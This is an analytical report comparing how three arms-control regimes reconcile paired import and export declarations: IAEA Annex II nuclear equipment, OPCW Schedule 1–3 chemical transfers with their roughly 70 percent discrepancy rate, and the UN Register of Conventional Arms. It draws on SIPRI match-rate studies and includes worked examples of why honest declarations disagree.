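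However, the IAEA can do less with this information. A buyer without a protocol has no duty under Article 2.a.(ix) to confirm the import, and it has not accepted complementary access. The agency can ask questions and use its powers under the safeguards agreement, such as special inspections, but those powers focus on nuclear material and are harder to use. If the seller has no protocol either, neither state has to report the equipment.

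### No published match rate

There seems to be no published match rate for Annex II exports. The IAEA could calculate one only for the shipments it asked importers to confirm, and it has reason to ask about unusual ones. If it queried 20 of 400 exports and importers confirmed 15, the match rate would be 75 percent for the queried exports, but that would be a poor estimate of the rate for the other 380.

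The agency could get a better estimate by querying a random sample. States might object, because Article 4 forbids the agency from verifying their declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Even a random sample would miss every export that the exporter left out of its declaration.

According to Sevini and colleagues, states under-report parts and components of larger plants because they sometimes think they need not declare them. The same can happen when a component goes to a laboratory or pilot project instead of a full facility. These omissions may not be deliberate, but they are hard to detect when importers do not report routinely. A centrifuge component sent to a small laboratory might matter more to the IAEA than a much larger part for a declared power reactor.

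### A voluntary scheme and an old list

The IAEA's staff originally wanted importers of equipment to report as well. In February 1992, after investigators had found how much Iraq's secret nuclear program relied on foreign suppliers, the staff proposed requiring states to report nuclear exports and having the agency verify the reports. Some board members resisted, and in June the staff dropped verification and proposed that all states report both exports and imports of certain equipment. The board was not prepared to make this mandatory either.

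Instead, in February 1993, the board endorsed the Voluntary Reporting Scheme. Participating states would report their exports and imports of nuclear material and their exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear materials. The board also invited states to report their imports of the listed equipment.

By 2022, 35 states and the European Union had committed to the scheme, but few states had submitted reports. Goodman and Stern think the protocol's compulsory reports have replaced it. This is a reasonable explanation for states with a protocol, because the IAEA does not expect them to report the same exports twice. The scheme could still be useful for exports the protocol does not cover.

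For convenience, the board borrowed the scheme's equipment list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The group calls its list the Trigger List. The board amended the scheme's version in 1994 and 1996, and that version became the basis of Annex II in 1997. Goodman and Stern say Annex II corresponds to the April 1994 edition of the suppliers' list, while Sevini and colleagues say it corresponds to the October 1995 edition.

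The suppliers continued to revise their own list, which reached its 14th revision in 2019. Annex II had not changed by May 2023. Sevini and colleagues list ten additions to the suppliers' list since 1997:

| Year | Items added to the suppliers' list |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals, heat exchangers, neutron detectors, heavy water upgrade systems |
| 2000 | Systems that convert uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride |
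| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields for reactors, neutron measurement systems for reprocessing plants, solidification or liquefaction stations for enrichment plants, ammonia converters for heavy water plants |

A supplier government may therefore have a complete license file on a shipment of enrichment plant valves without having to report the sale to the IAEA. The importing state does not have to confirm the sale either, so comparing declarations cannot reveal the transfer, even if both states follow every rule. A list of AI chips would become outdated much faster. If a treaty listed particular chip models and nobody updated the list for 26 years, nearly all the chips in use would be missing from it.

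### Whether to update Annex II

The protocol's drafters expected the list to need regular updates and made updating it easier than amending an ordinary treaty. Under Article 16.b, the IAEA's board can change either annex on the advice of an expert working group that any member state may join. The change takes effect four months later for every state with a protocol, so states do not end up using different lists. As of May 2023, nobody had formally proposed starting this process.

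Sevini and colleagues describe updating Annex II to match the current suppliers' list as a relatively easy step. Governments in the suppliers group already control exports of these items, so they should have most of the necessary records. An update could also clarify vague entries, which might reduce accidental omissions. New technology is another reason for an update. Mayhew lists electrorefiners, which can separate material from spent nuclear fuel, as a possible gap, and small modular reactors may add more.

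A bigger change would be adding dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Iraq bought such equipment for its secret program, and Annex II does not cover it. The drafters worded the annex so that the board could add dual-use equipment later. But many dual-use goods go to ordinary factories, so the IAEA would probably receive far more reports of innocent sales. The case for adding the suppliers' ten newer items seems stronger, because they are more specifically nuclear and exporters already have to identify them.

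Some states fear that a new list would force them to change their laws. Rockwood found that states had difficulty changing their legislation when they first adopted the protocol, and four months might not be enough to do it again. States outside the suppliers group may also be reluctant to accept a list that its members wrote. Supporters have yet to show how much an update would help. Goodman and Stern note that two papers at a 2022 IAEA symposium suggested that the agency's staff explain the expected effects, so that governments could weigh them against the extra reporting.

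One attempt to get the annexes reviewed has already failed for political reasons. In 2005, the board set up Committee 25 to consider ways of strengthening safeguards. The agency's staff suggested that the committee recommend a working group for the review, but the committee met six times over two years without agreeing on any recommendations.

Sevini and colleagues therefore suggest starting with informal talks between IAEA staff and a small group of countries that have the relevant technology, then gradually including others. The board would set up the formal working group only near the end, once support was widespread. Goodman and Stern suggest first reviving the Voluntary Reporting Scheme and updating its list, since the board can change that list through a separate procedure. Willing exporters could then report the newer items without waiting for an amendment to Annex II. But other exporters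 could decline to take part, and the IAEA would still have no right to demand confirmation from the buyers.

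## Scheduled chemicals: why about 70 percent of declared transfers disagree

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report their imports and exports of listed chemicals every year, so the OPCW routinely receives the pairs of reports that the IAEA mostly lacks for nuclear equipment. For trade in 2023, the OPCW (2025) found that the two reports disagreed for 567 of 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70 percent. The causes it lists are mostly paperwork problems, such as wrong units, shipments that crossed the new year and differing national rules. The rate has stayed between 70 and 75 percent since at least 2019, despite several attempts to lower it.

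### What states declare

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, from highest to lowest risk. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and has its own reporting rules. Schedule 2 consists mainly of weapon ingredients that industry also uses in modest amounts, for example in flame retardants. Schedule 3 contains common industrial chemicals that can also serve as weapons or weapon ingredients. One, triethanolamine, goes into cosmetics and detergents, but a chemist can turn it into a nitrogen mustard.

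Within 90 days of the end of each calendar year, members must declare their imports and exports of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. These figures are aggregate national data, meaning totals for the whole country, and they include no information about individual shipments or companies. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives the thresholds above which a state must declare its yearly total:

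| Group | Threshold per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | BZ, an incapacitating agent |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg | Amiton, a nerve agent |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | Dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | Triethanolamine |

According to the handbook, countries do not trade declarable amounts of the first two groups, so only the 1-tonne and 30-tonne thresholds matter in practice.

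A state whose total exceeds the threshold must also break it down by partner country. It gives the quantity for each partner with which it traded more than the threshold, but for the others it need only write "<30 tonnes" or the equivalent. Suppose country B imports 25 tonnes of triethanolamine from A and 20 tonnes from C. Its total of 45 tonnes is over the threshold, so it must declare both imports, but it can list each as "<30 tonnes". If B had imported only the 25 tonnes from A, it would not have to declare anything.

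States also declare how much of each chemical they produced. For Schedule 2 chemicals they add how much they processed and consumed, but for Schedule 3 they do not. Without those figures, the OPCW cannot work out how much of a Schedule 3 chemical a country should have left.

### The test for a discrepancy

The OPCW's staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, apply the discrepancy rule to each chemical and each pair of countries. As a formula:

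**discrepancy if |declared export − declared import| > declaration threshold**

If one state declared nothing, its figure counts as zero.

Because the threshold is a fixed weight, the test is strict for large flows and lenient for small ones. Declarations of 10,000 and 9,960 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical differ by only 0.4 percent, but they count as a discrepancy. Declarations of 59 and 31 tonnes differ by almost half and count as a match. A fixed weight can be justified, since 40 missing tonnes would make the same amount of poison whatever the size of the declared trade. But it means a discrepancy may be a tiny error in a large, well-documented flow.

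Rounding can create discrepancies even in the largest flows. States declare quantities to three significant figures, so a 2-tonne difference between 12,349 and 12,351 tonnes becomes a 100-tonne difference between 12,300 and 12,400.

### Five years of figures

| Year of trade | All declared transfers | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Discrepancy rate | States involved in discrepancies |
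|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 1,574 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2021 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The 2019 counts come from the Stimson Center, and the 2020 counts come from the OPCW's report on its work in 2021. The next two annual reports, OPCW (2023) and OPCW (2024), contain the counts for 2021 and 2022. The 2023 counts, which the OPCW published in November 2025, seem to be the newest.

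In these figures, a "transfer" is all the trade in one chemical from one country to another during a year, however many shipments that took, because states declare only yearly totals. The denominator of 807 includes transfers that only one side reported, as long as the reported quantity was above the threshold. It leaves out 806 smaller transfers. If those all counted as matches, the rate of disagreement for 2023 would fall to 35 percent.

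The denominator also leaves out exports to countries that have not joined the convention. Seven members declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries in 2023. The exporter must obtain a certificate that names the end user but does not have to send it to the OPCW. The importing country has no duty to declare anything, so only the exporter reports these transfers.

One mistake can produce two discrepancies. Suppose country A exports 40 tonnes of diethyl phosphite to country B, and B's official records it as dimethyl phosphite. Neither A's declared export nor B's declared import then has a match. If all 567 discrepancies in 2023 had come in such pairs, they would represent about 284 real transfers. Adding the 240 transfers that matched would give a total of 524, of which 54 percent would have a problem. Double counting of this kind could therefore explain only part of the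 70 percent.

The annual reports do not state how large the gaps were or how many arose because one side declared nothing. Those figures would help a lot in judging whether most discrepancies are differences of a few percent, which is a measurement problem, or one-sided reports, which leave it unclear where much of the material went.

### Why honest declarations disagree

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists the main causes of discrepancies and explains which ones require a state to correct its declaration.

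| Cause | Example | Must the state correct its declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting or unit error | An official enters 15,000 kg as 15,000 tonnes | Yes |
| Misidentified chemical | An official confuses two similar names | Yes |
| Wrong weight for a mixture | A state declares the whole mixture instead of the listed chemical in it | Yes |
| Year-end shipment | The goods leave in December and arrive in January | No |
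| Different national rules | Only one state counts weak mixtures | No, if its rule is stricter than the OPCW's |
| Wrong country | The exporter names a transit country | Yes |
| Free port | The government does not know about the shipment | Yes, once it finds out |
| Missing declaration | The state has not filed | It must file one |

Drafting errors are among the most frequent causes. For example, "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in countries that use a decimal comma, and one thousand five hundred in others. Such a mistake is easy to notice when it affects a country's whole total. Members declared about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 trade for 2023, so an entry of 15,000 tonnes from one country would obviously be wrong. The mistake is harder to notice when it affects only one of 30 shipments.

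Chemicals are easy to misidentify. The registry numbers of phosphorus oxychloride and sulfur monochloride, 10025-87-3 and 10025-67-9, differ only in their last three digits. Trade names also cause confusion, because a company may sell several products under one brand, only some of which contain a listed chemical.

Declarations of a mixture can disagree even if neither state makes a mistake. One common flame retardant consists of two Schedule 2 chemicals, and the mixture and its two components have separate registry numbers. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of the mixture, while the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one component and 35.4 tonnes of the other. The components add up to exactly 58 tonnes, but the comparison shows three discrepancies, one for each registry number.

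States also differ on which mixtures to count. Under the OPCW's rules, a mixture does not have to be declared if it contains 30 percent or less of a chemical from Schedule 3 or part B of Schedule 2, but a state may set a lower limit. In another of the examples, State A counts everything above 10 percent and declares an export of 25.8 tonnes. State B uses the 30 percent limit and declares an import of 21 tonnes. The 4.8-tonne gap is well above the 1-tonne threshold, but neither state has to change its figure.

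Even two states with the same rule can declare different totals. Suppose states A and B both require a company to report its trade in a Schedule 2 chemical only if it trades at least 1 tonne a year. Three exporters in A sell 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7 tonnes to a single importer in B. Only the first exporter has to report, so A declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importer reports all 2.6 and B declares that amount. The convention's threshold applies to the national total, so A should have included the other two sales, but its own law did not require those exporters to report them. The United Kingdom avoids this problem by applying no minimum threshold, according to the UK Government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

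Some discrepancies result from naming the wrong country. Officials choose from a list of codes, and the handbook warns them not to record trade with Switzerland under SWZ, the code for Swaziland, and not to confuse South Korea with North Korea. An importer may also name the country that made the chemical or sent the invoice, instead of the country that dispatched the chemical.

Chemicals that move through a free port or free trade zone can go undeclared by the country that hosts it. If 60 tonnes of triethanolamine arrive in a free port in country B from country A, and a trader ships them on to country C, the chemical may never pass through B's customs. B then declares neither the import nor the export, so A's declared export to B and C's declared import from B both lack a match.

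Many states file late or do not file at all. For 2023, 124 states took part in Schedule 3 trade, but the OPCW counted only 102 that had submitted a declaration of any kind. At least 22 states therefore appear in the trade figures only because a partner named them. Some of these may have traded too little to owe a declaration. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 101 states declared their activities for 2024, 25 of them after the deadline. Kuwait filed its 2024 declaration on March 30, 2026, the day before the declaration for 2025 was due.

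According to the handbook, problems with production figures are relatively infrequent, unlike those with import and export figures. That may be true, but there is no second report of production to compare the figures with, so errors could go unnoticed.

The list of causes does not include deliberate omission, which is understandable in a form that states fill in about themselves.

### A worked correction

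The OPCW's guidance includes an example in which country A declares an export of 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine to country B, and country B declares an import of 20 tonnes. The gap is 35 tonnes, so the OPCW reports a discrepancy. Country A checks its records and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were triethanolamine.

| | A's first figure | A's corrected figure | B's figure | Gap before | Gap after |
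|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 tonnes | 35 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Triethanolamine | 11 tonnes, declared as "<30" | 31 tonnes | 32 tonnes | 21 tonnes | 1 tonne |

After the correction, both gaps are below 30 tonnes, so the OPCW no longer counts a discrepancy. A can correct the methyldiethanolamine figure on the reply form, but it has to amend its triethanolamine declaration separately, because its exports to B are now above the threshold.

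The correction explains only 20 of the 35 tonnes. The other 15 remain unexplained, and the OPCW's test does not require an explanation. The example also shows how a threshold can hide half of a mistake. A had declared both chemicals incorrectly, but the letter it received covered only methyldiethanolamine, because the gap for triethanolamine was too small and A had declared its export only as "<30".

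### Letters, replies and amendments

The Secretariat writes to both states each year. Its letters list the chemical, the two countries and the quantity each declared, with a blank where a state declared nothing. Each state sees only the discrepancies that involve it.

In this respect the OPCW is more open than the IAEA, which may not show one state another's report. An official in B who sees that A declared 40 tonnes knows what to look for. But B could also close the case simply by adopting A's figure.

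The handbook suggests that officials first compare the letter with their own declaration and with earlier letters, because one discrepancy often explains another. If B has an unmatched import of 60 tonnes from A and C has an unmatched export of 60 tonnes to B, the two may be the same shipment. Officials can then look for data entry errors, compare the total with customs and licensing records, and check with the companies.

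These checks can turn up mistakes that are not obvious from the letter. A company often asks for a license to export more than it expects to sell, so a government that adds up licenses will overstate its exports. Companies may report for a fiscal year instead of a calendar year. A trader and the factory that bought from it may both report the same import.

If the error is not in its own records, the state can contact its partner, but confidentiality rules often make this difficult. Some states' laws forbid giving trade data to another government, even to settle a discrepancy. The OPCW classifies its letters at the highest secrecy level of the declarations they draw on, and some states cannot easily process "highly protected" information electronically. Others have replied by ordinary email and accidentally disclosed their partner's classified data. The Secretariat now gives each discrepancy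 a code, so that officials can discuss it without naming the other country. A government that cannot share figures can still give hints, such as the approximate arrival date or the port, or ask its company to contact the buyer.

The state reports the result on a form, choosing a cause from a menu and entering the quantity that cause explains. If the cause is a mistake, the form also serves as the amendment to the declaration. If the cause is a year-end shipment, the declarations stay unchanged, and the Secretariat deducts the quantity from the discrepancies in both years.

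One item on the menu is "not identified", which a state chooses when it has checked its data and found neither an error nor another explanation for the gap. If both states give this answer, both declarations stand and the discrepancy remains unresolved. Allowing this answer is better than pressing an honest official to invent a correction, but a state hiding an import would naturally choose it too.

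States face few consequences for replying slowly to questions about transfer discrepancies. The OPCW's governing council has urged states to answer most questions about their declarations within 90 days, but that target does not cover these discrepancies. If a state does not reply within 90 days to a question about whether inspectors may visit a plant, the Secretariat informs the council, but the handbook describes no such step for discrepancies.

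According to the annual reports, the Secretariat continued to follow up with the states concerned, but the reports do not give the share of discrepancies that were resolved. Their passages on discrepancies do not mention any inspection or finding of non-compliance that began with a discrepancy. This is weak evidence that there were none, because much of the correspondence is confidential.

Inspectors would often have trouble following up a discrepancy anyway. Their routine visits (200 in 2024) are to declared plants. A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical does not have to be declared, so a trading company's warehouse is normally undeclared. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member's territory, but none did in 2021 or 2024.

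### Attempts to reduce discrepancies

In 2008 the members agreed to define an import or export as the physical movement of a chemical from one state's territory to another's, excluding transit. The importer names the state that dispatched the chemical, regardless of where it was made, and the exporter names the intended destination.

This definition would solve the resale problem in ordinary trade statistics. Suppose A sells a chemical to a distributor in C, who later resells it to B. A declares an export to C, and C declares an import from A. After the resale, C declares an export to B, and B declares an import from C, the state that dispatched it. If the chemical only changes ships in C, A declares an export to B, B declares an import from A, and C declares nothing. In both cases, every export declaration has a matching import declaration.

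The definition still depends on what the exporter knows. If A thinks the chemical will stay in C, but the buyer has already arranged to send it on to B, A and B will name different countries. The definition is also voluntary, and nine years later the OPCW was still asking states whether they had adopted it. It cannot prevent errors unrelated to geography, such as wrong units.

Until the end of 2016, phosgene shared an international customs code with six other scheduled chemicals, so customs records could not show which of the seven had arrived. Since January 2017, the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals have had their own codes, except for methyldiethanolamine and ethyldiethanolamine, which still share one.

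The new codes do not seem to have changed the overall rate of disagreement much. The rate was 71 percent in 2019, and it has hardly changed since. The Stimson Center found that the rates for the years just before 2019 were consistent with that figure. Without comparable figures from before 2017, it is hard to rule out that the codes helped at first. The codes help only where the officials who prepare the declaration receive customs data, and some customs services may have no authority to share it. A customs code also does not show how much of a listed chemical a mixture contains.

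The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017) asked each government where its figures came from, which thresholds it used, and whether it told the Secretariat about year-end shipments. It covered these practices because the Secretariat had reviewed the explanations that states gave for discrepancies in 2015 and found that the most common causes were differences in how states applied the agreed guidelines and collected their data.

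The cause of the discrepancies affects which remedy could work. Better software and training can reduce typing errors. But differences in national rules will cause the same discrepancies every year until governments change them, however careful their officials are. A survey can identify those governments, but the OPCW cannot change their laws.

In 2022, members discussed a prototype for recording chemical transfers on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties share. If exporter and importer confirmed the same entry, many clerical errors would disappear. But the OPCW would lose the second report of each transfer, as the United States and Canada did when they began to share import records.

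### Why the rate has barely moved

The published rate seems to measure declarations before most of the follow-up has happened. In each annual report, the OPCW counts the discrepancies in the declarations it received that year, which cover the previous year's trade. Even if states resolved every discrepancy two years later, the next report could still show 70 percent. The stable rate is therefore evidence that first declarations have not improved, but it does not show whether the follow-up works.

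The follow-up also corrects old figures but does not necessarily change how a state produces new ones. Suppose B explains that it leaves out small importers because its law does not require them to report. The Secretariat now understands the discrepancy, but B's declaration next year will have the same gap. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January will also keep causing discrepancies.

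Getting declarations from states that do not file is harder. At the end of 2023, 128 of the convention's 193 members had reported legislation covering all the basic measures it requires, and without such laws a government may be unable to make traders report. The number of states filing declarations rose from 85 in 2023 to 102 in 2024, while the number of discrepancies fell only from 592 to 567. Some of the additional declarations may have reported no trade, though, so these figures are weak evidence about whether more filing reduces discrepancies.

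Governments also have little reason to make discrepancies a priority. A state with many discrepancies receives a longer letter, but the OPCW publishes only the number of states involved, not their names. Naming them could be unfair, because each discrepancy involves two states, and a careful government that trades with many careless ones would be listed as often as they are.

The OPCW planned to release a new version of its declaration software in 2024 but did not, partly because members showed too little interest in new features.

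Outsiders cannot tell whether the 70 percent consists mainly of harmless differences that officials have explained or of trade that nobody has accounted for. It would help if the OPCW broke down the discrepancies by cause and reported how many remain unresolved after two years.

### Schedule 1 transfers

Declarations for Schedule 1 chemicals match much more often. The sending and receiving states must both notify the OPCW before each transfer, normally at least 30 days ahead, and both must include it in their yearly declarations. For 2023, both states declared 28 of 29 transfers, and only the receiving state declared the other one.

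| Year of trade | Transfers | Both states notified | Both states notified and declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| 2022 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2023 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 81 | 78 | 71 |

The OPCW accounts for only 22 of the 23 transfers in 2021, so the second column of results could be one higher.

The mismatch rate of 3 percent in 2023 was unusually low. Over the four years the rate was 12 percent, and both states notified and declared the other 88 percent of transfers. There are so few transfers that one forgotten form changes the rate a lot. In 2022 a single one-sided report produced a rate of 10 percent.

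The advance notices were more complete than the yearly declarations. Both states gave notice of at least 78 of the 81 transfers, but in seven of those cases only one of them declared the transfer afterwards. One likely reason is that officials send an advance notice while they are arranging the shipment, but have to find it again in their records for the yearly declaration. If only one notice arrives, the Secretariat can also contact the other state before the chemical leaves.

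The comparison with Schedules 2 and 3 is not quite fair, because the Schedule 1 figures count a transfer as matched if both states reported it, even if they gave different quantities. Declarations of 55 and 20 tonnes would count as a match.

Schedule 1 trade is also much easier to track. Members may send these chemicals only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country, which rules out the resale that complicates other trade. In 2024 there were only 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities, in 24 countries, so officials usually know who might be sending or receiving the chemicals. The figures do not show how much of the difference comes from advance notice and how much from these other rules.

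A mismatch is a more useful warning when mismatches are rare. A missing report is easy to notice among 29 transfers, whereas a concealed Schedule 3 import would be one of more than 500 discrepancies. But the two governments arrange each shipment together and can easily copy the quantity from the same document, so their notices are not fully independent.

Extending the system to Schedule 3 would greatly increase the OPCW's workload. Members declared about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 trade for 2023. If the average shipment were 20 tonnes, that would be about 28,000 shipments, and the OPCW would have to handle 57,000 notices a year instead of about 60.

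## Conventional arms: public reports that nobody is charged with reconciling

Governments report their yearly imports and exports of major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and the UN publishes the reports country by country. Anyone can compare an exporter's figure with the importer's. When a researcher did this for 2017, only 20 of 81 comparable export entries had a match. The OPCW writes confidentially to both states about each discrepancy in chemical trade, but no UN body seems to have the same task for conventional arms.

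### What governments report

The UN General Assembly created the Register in December 1991, the year after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Assembly hoped that openness about arms purchases would increase trust between states and give early warning of dangerous build-ups. By May 31 each year, governments report the previous year's trade in seven categories: battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, large-caliber artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. The UN also asks about small arms.

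An exporter reports how many items it sent to each country in each category, and an importer reports how many it received from each. Many governments also describe the weapons, but Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022) note in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* that China and Russia give only numbers. If Russia reports sending 12 combat aircraft to a country that reports receiving 12, an analyst cannot be sure that both reports refer to the same aircraft.

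Governments may also report how many weapons they hold and how many they bought from domestic manufacturers. If they all did, analysts could check each country's stock against its production and trade. But only four states reported domestic purchases for 2021, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

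Reporting to the Register is voluntary. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs it, counts 175 states that have reported at least once. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. That figure includes transfers reported by only the exporter or only the importer, and the share reported by both is much smaller.

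### Who can ask about a mismatch

UNODA helps governments report by offering an online form, a practical guide and a yearly training workshop. The Secretary-General then publishes their submissions, which filled 157 pages in the United Nations (2025) edition. About every three years, a group of governmental experts reviews the Register. According to the 2016 group's report (United Nations, 2016), the General Assembly wanted these reviews to cover the Register's scope and participation in it.

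The people doing this work do not appear to ask two governments why their figures differ. Governments can ask each other, but Holtom and colleagues write that such exchanges are usually confidential. Outsiders therefore rarely learn the explanation for a discrepancy in the arms trade. They can still see individual discrepancies, whereas for chemicals they see only totals.

### The reports for 2014

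The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps its own database of arms transfers, made an early comparison of the reports for 2014. SIPRI (2015) found 50 cases in which both the exporting and the importing state had filed a report for the year. In five, the two sides agreed exactly. In six, both listed the transfer but gave different numbers. In the other 39, only one side listed it.

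For each of those 39 one-sided reports, both governments had taken part in the Register, but one of them had not listed the transfer.

The comparison was made before many reports had come in. As of mid-September 2015, five of the ten largest exporters (Russia, China, France, Italy and Israel) did not appear to have reported. Their reports might have raised or lowered the 10 percent match rate.

### The reports for 2017

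A later SIPRI paper, *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019), covered more reports and used a looser test. It compared "lines", the single entries in a government's report. Poland's report, for example, had one line for 23 tanks sent to Czechia and another for three sent to Germany.

Wezeman counted two lines as a match if both sides reported the same weapon and their numbers differed by no more than 25 percent. If either side had not described the weapons, roughly equal numbers in the same category were enough.

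| Result | Export lines | Import lines |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 20 | 20 |
| Partner filed a report, but no line matches | 61 | 33 |
| Partner filed no report | 141 | 7 |
| Item outside the Register's scope, or an error | 78 | 23 |
| No recipient named | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 306 | 83 |

The six lines without a recipient came from Italy, which gave only totals for each category that year.

The match rate is 25 percent for the 81 comparable export lines and 38 percent for the 53 comparable import lines. The import rate is higher only because importers listed fewer transfers. Calculating a single rate would require knowing how many of the unmatched lines describe the same transfer in different ways. The rate would be 25 percent of 81 transfers if all 33 unmatched import lines had a counterpart among the 61 unmatched export lines, and 18 percent of 114 transfers if none did.

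This is not clearly better than the result for 2014. If SIPRI had also counted the six cases with different numbers as matches, its rate would have been 22 percent instead of 10.

### States that file nothing

Half of the export lines, 153 of 306, recorded exports to states that filed no report for 2017. (The table shows 141, probably because the other 12 were for items outside the Register's scope.) These one-sided reports don't show that anybody concealed a particular shipment, because the importing government reported nothing.

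Only 48 states, a quarter of the UN's members, had reported by March 2019. They included nine of the ten largest exporters of 2013–17 but only three of the ten largest importers. Reports came from 36 of 47 European states, but from only one of 54 African states and one of 15 in the Middle East, the region that had prompted the Register's creation.

Persuading more importers to report would give analysts more pairs to compare, but most pairs might still disagree. If each of the 141 lines without a counterpart had one, and they matched at the same rate as the 81 comparable lines, there would be about 35 more matches and 106 more discrepancies.

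The exporters named 86 countries as recipients. Of these, 33 filed a report, and 15 of those reported no imports, contradicting the exporters. Some of these contradictions may be harmless, since exporters also list museum pieces, but they give an analyst a better place to start asking questions than the 53 recipients that filed nothing.

Such "nil" reports have become much rarer. Holtom and colleagues found that they averaged 59 percent of submissions in 2000–2003 but made up only 10 percent for 2020. Participation peaked at 124 states in 2001. If 59 percent of those reports were nil, about 73 states had no trade to report, so much of the later decline could have come from such states. The 2022 expert group blamed the decline on a lack of staff, overlapping reporting duties, and doubts about whether the Register helps with problems such as terrorism and organized crime.

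To make nil reports easier, the 2016 expert group recommended that a state with no plans to buy weapons in the seven categories be able to file one nil report for up to three years. This saves work, but for any year that has not ended, the report is a statement of intent, which is weaker evidence than one that an official writes after checking the year's records. Luxembourg, for example, filed a nil report in 2017 that covered both 2016 and 2017.

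### Why most items matched when most lines did not

Only 24 percent of all import lines matched, but the match rate is much higher if an analyst counts weapons instead of lines. Importers reported 9,663 items for 2017, and Wezeman reports that 6,610 of them matched, or 68 percent. However, the figures for the seven categories add up to 6,160, so the printed total seems to have two digits swapped. The corrected rate is 64 percent.

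| Category | Exported items | Of which matched | Imported items | Of which matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 191 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 2,816 | 70 | 512 | 113 |
| Large-caliber artillery | 1,242 | 28 | 619 | 51 |
| Combat aircraft | 179 | 23 | 108 | 20 |
| Attack helicopters | 154 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Warships | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Missiles and launchers | 19,923 | 5,920 | 8,390 | 5,956 |
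| Total | 24,524 | 6,061 | 9,663 | 6,160 |

Missiles explain the difference. A country may buy a few warships but thousands of missiles, so missiles and their launchers make up 87 percent of the imported items and 97 percent of the matched ones. Without them, only 16 percent of imported items matched (204 of 1,273), and the rate for exports falls to 3 percent. Counting items also gives a missile the same weight as a warship.

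The match rate for tanks also depends heavily on whose reports an analyst starts from. Importers reported 21 tanks and exporters reported 191, and 20 tanks matched. That is about 95% of the importers' total but only about 10% of the exporters', so an analyst who started only from the importers' reports would wrongly conclude that the system works almost perfectly.

The figures for armored vehicles are harder to explain. In the matched lines, exporters reported 70 vehicles and importers reported 113, a larger gap than a 25 percent tolerance should allow. Wezeman moved a few entries that were in the wrong category, which may explain part of the gap, but the number of true matches could be slightly lower than 20.

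### Why governments disagree when both report

Governments define "transfer" differently. The United States does not report weapons that it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the countries that receive them often report them as imports. Only the importer then reports the transfer, even though both governments followed their own rules.

States also choose different dates for recording a transfer. The United States did not report several F-16 fighters that it handed over to Iraq in 2014, possibly because the aircraft did not fly to Iraq until 2015. It also reported sending 20 F-16s to Egypt in 2013, although public sources indicated that it had delivered only eight before suspending most military aid. The other 12 arrived in mid-2015, so an accurate Egyptian report for 2013 would have listed eight.

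Some exporters base their reports on licenses instead of counting deliveries. The United Kingdom reported sending eight Typhoon fighters to Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported delivering 11. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average from export licenses that are valid for several years. If a license covers 24 aircraft over three years, and the manufacturer delivers 11, then 8, then 5, the government reports eight every year. Its figure is right only in the second year, but the three-year totals agree.

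Weapons that arrive in pieces may not appear in either the exporter's or the importer's report. India's report for 2014 left out many Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft that India had assembled from kits or built under license. Exporters generally do not report kits either, and some importers list the finished weapons as domestic production. UNIDIR describes a shift toward kit assembly and licensed production, so the Register may miss a growing part of the trade even if every state reports.

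Governments are especially secretive about missiles. Wezeman suggests this is because missiles are ammunition, and a country's ammunition stock often reveals more about its ability to fight a war than its number of tanks or aircraft does. Australia reported importing missiles or launchers from the United States in 2017 but gave the quantity as "Not declared", while the US report gave it as four. Sweden marked its quantities as classified, and China did not declare how many it had sent to Pakistan. Even when two reports cannot match, having both is useful because one government may publish what the other withholds.

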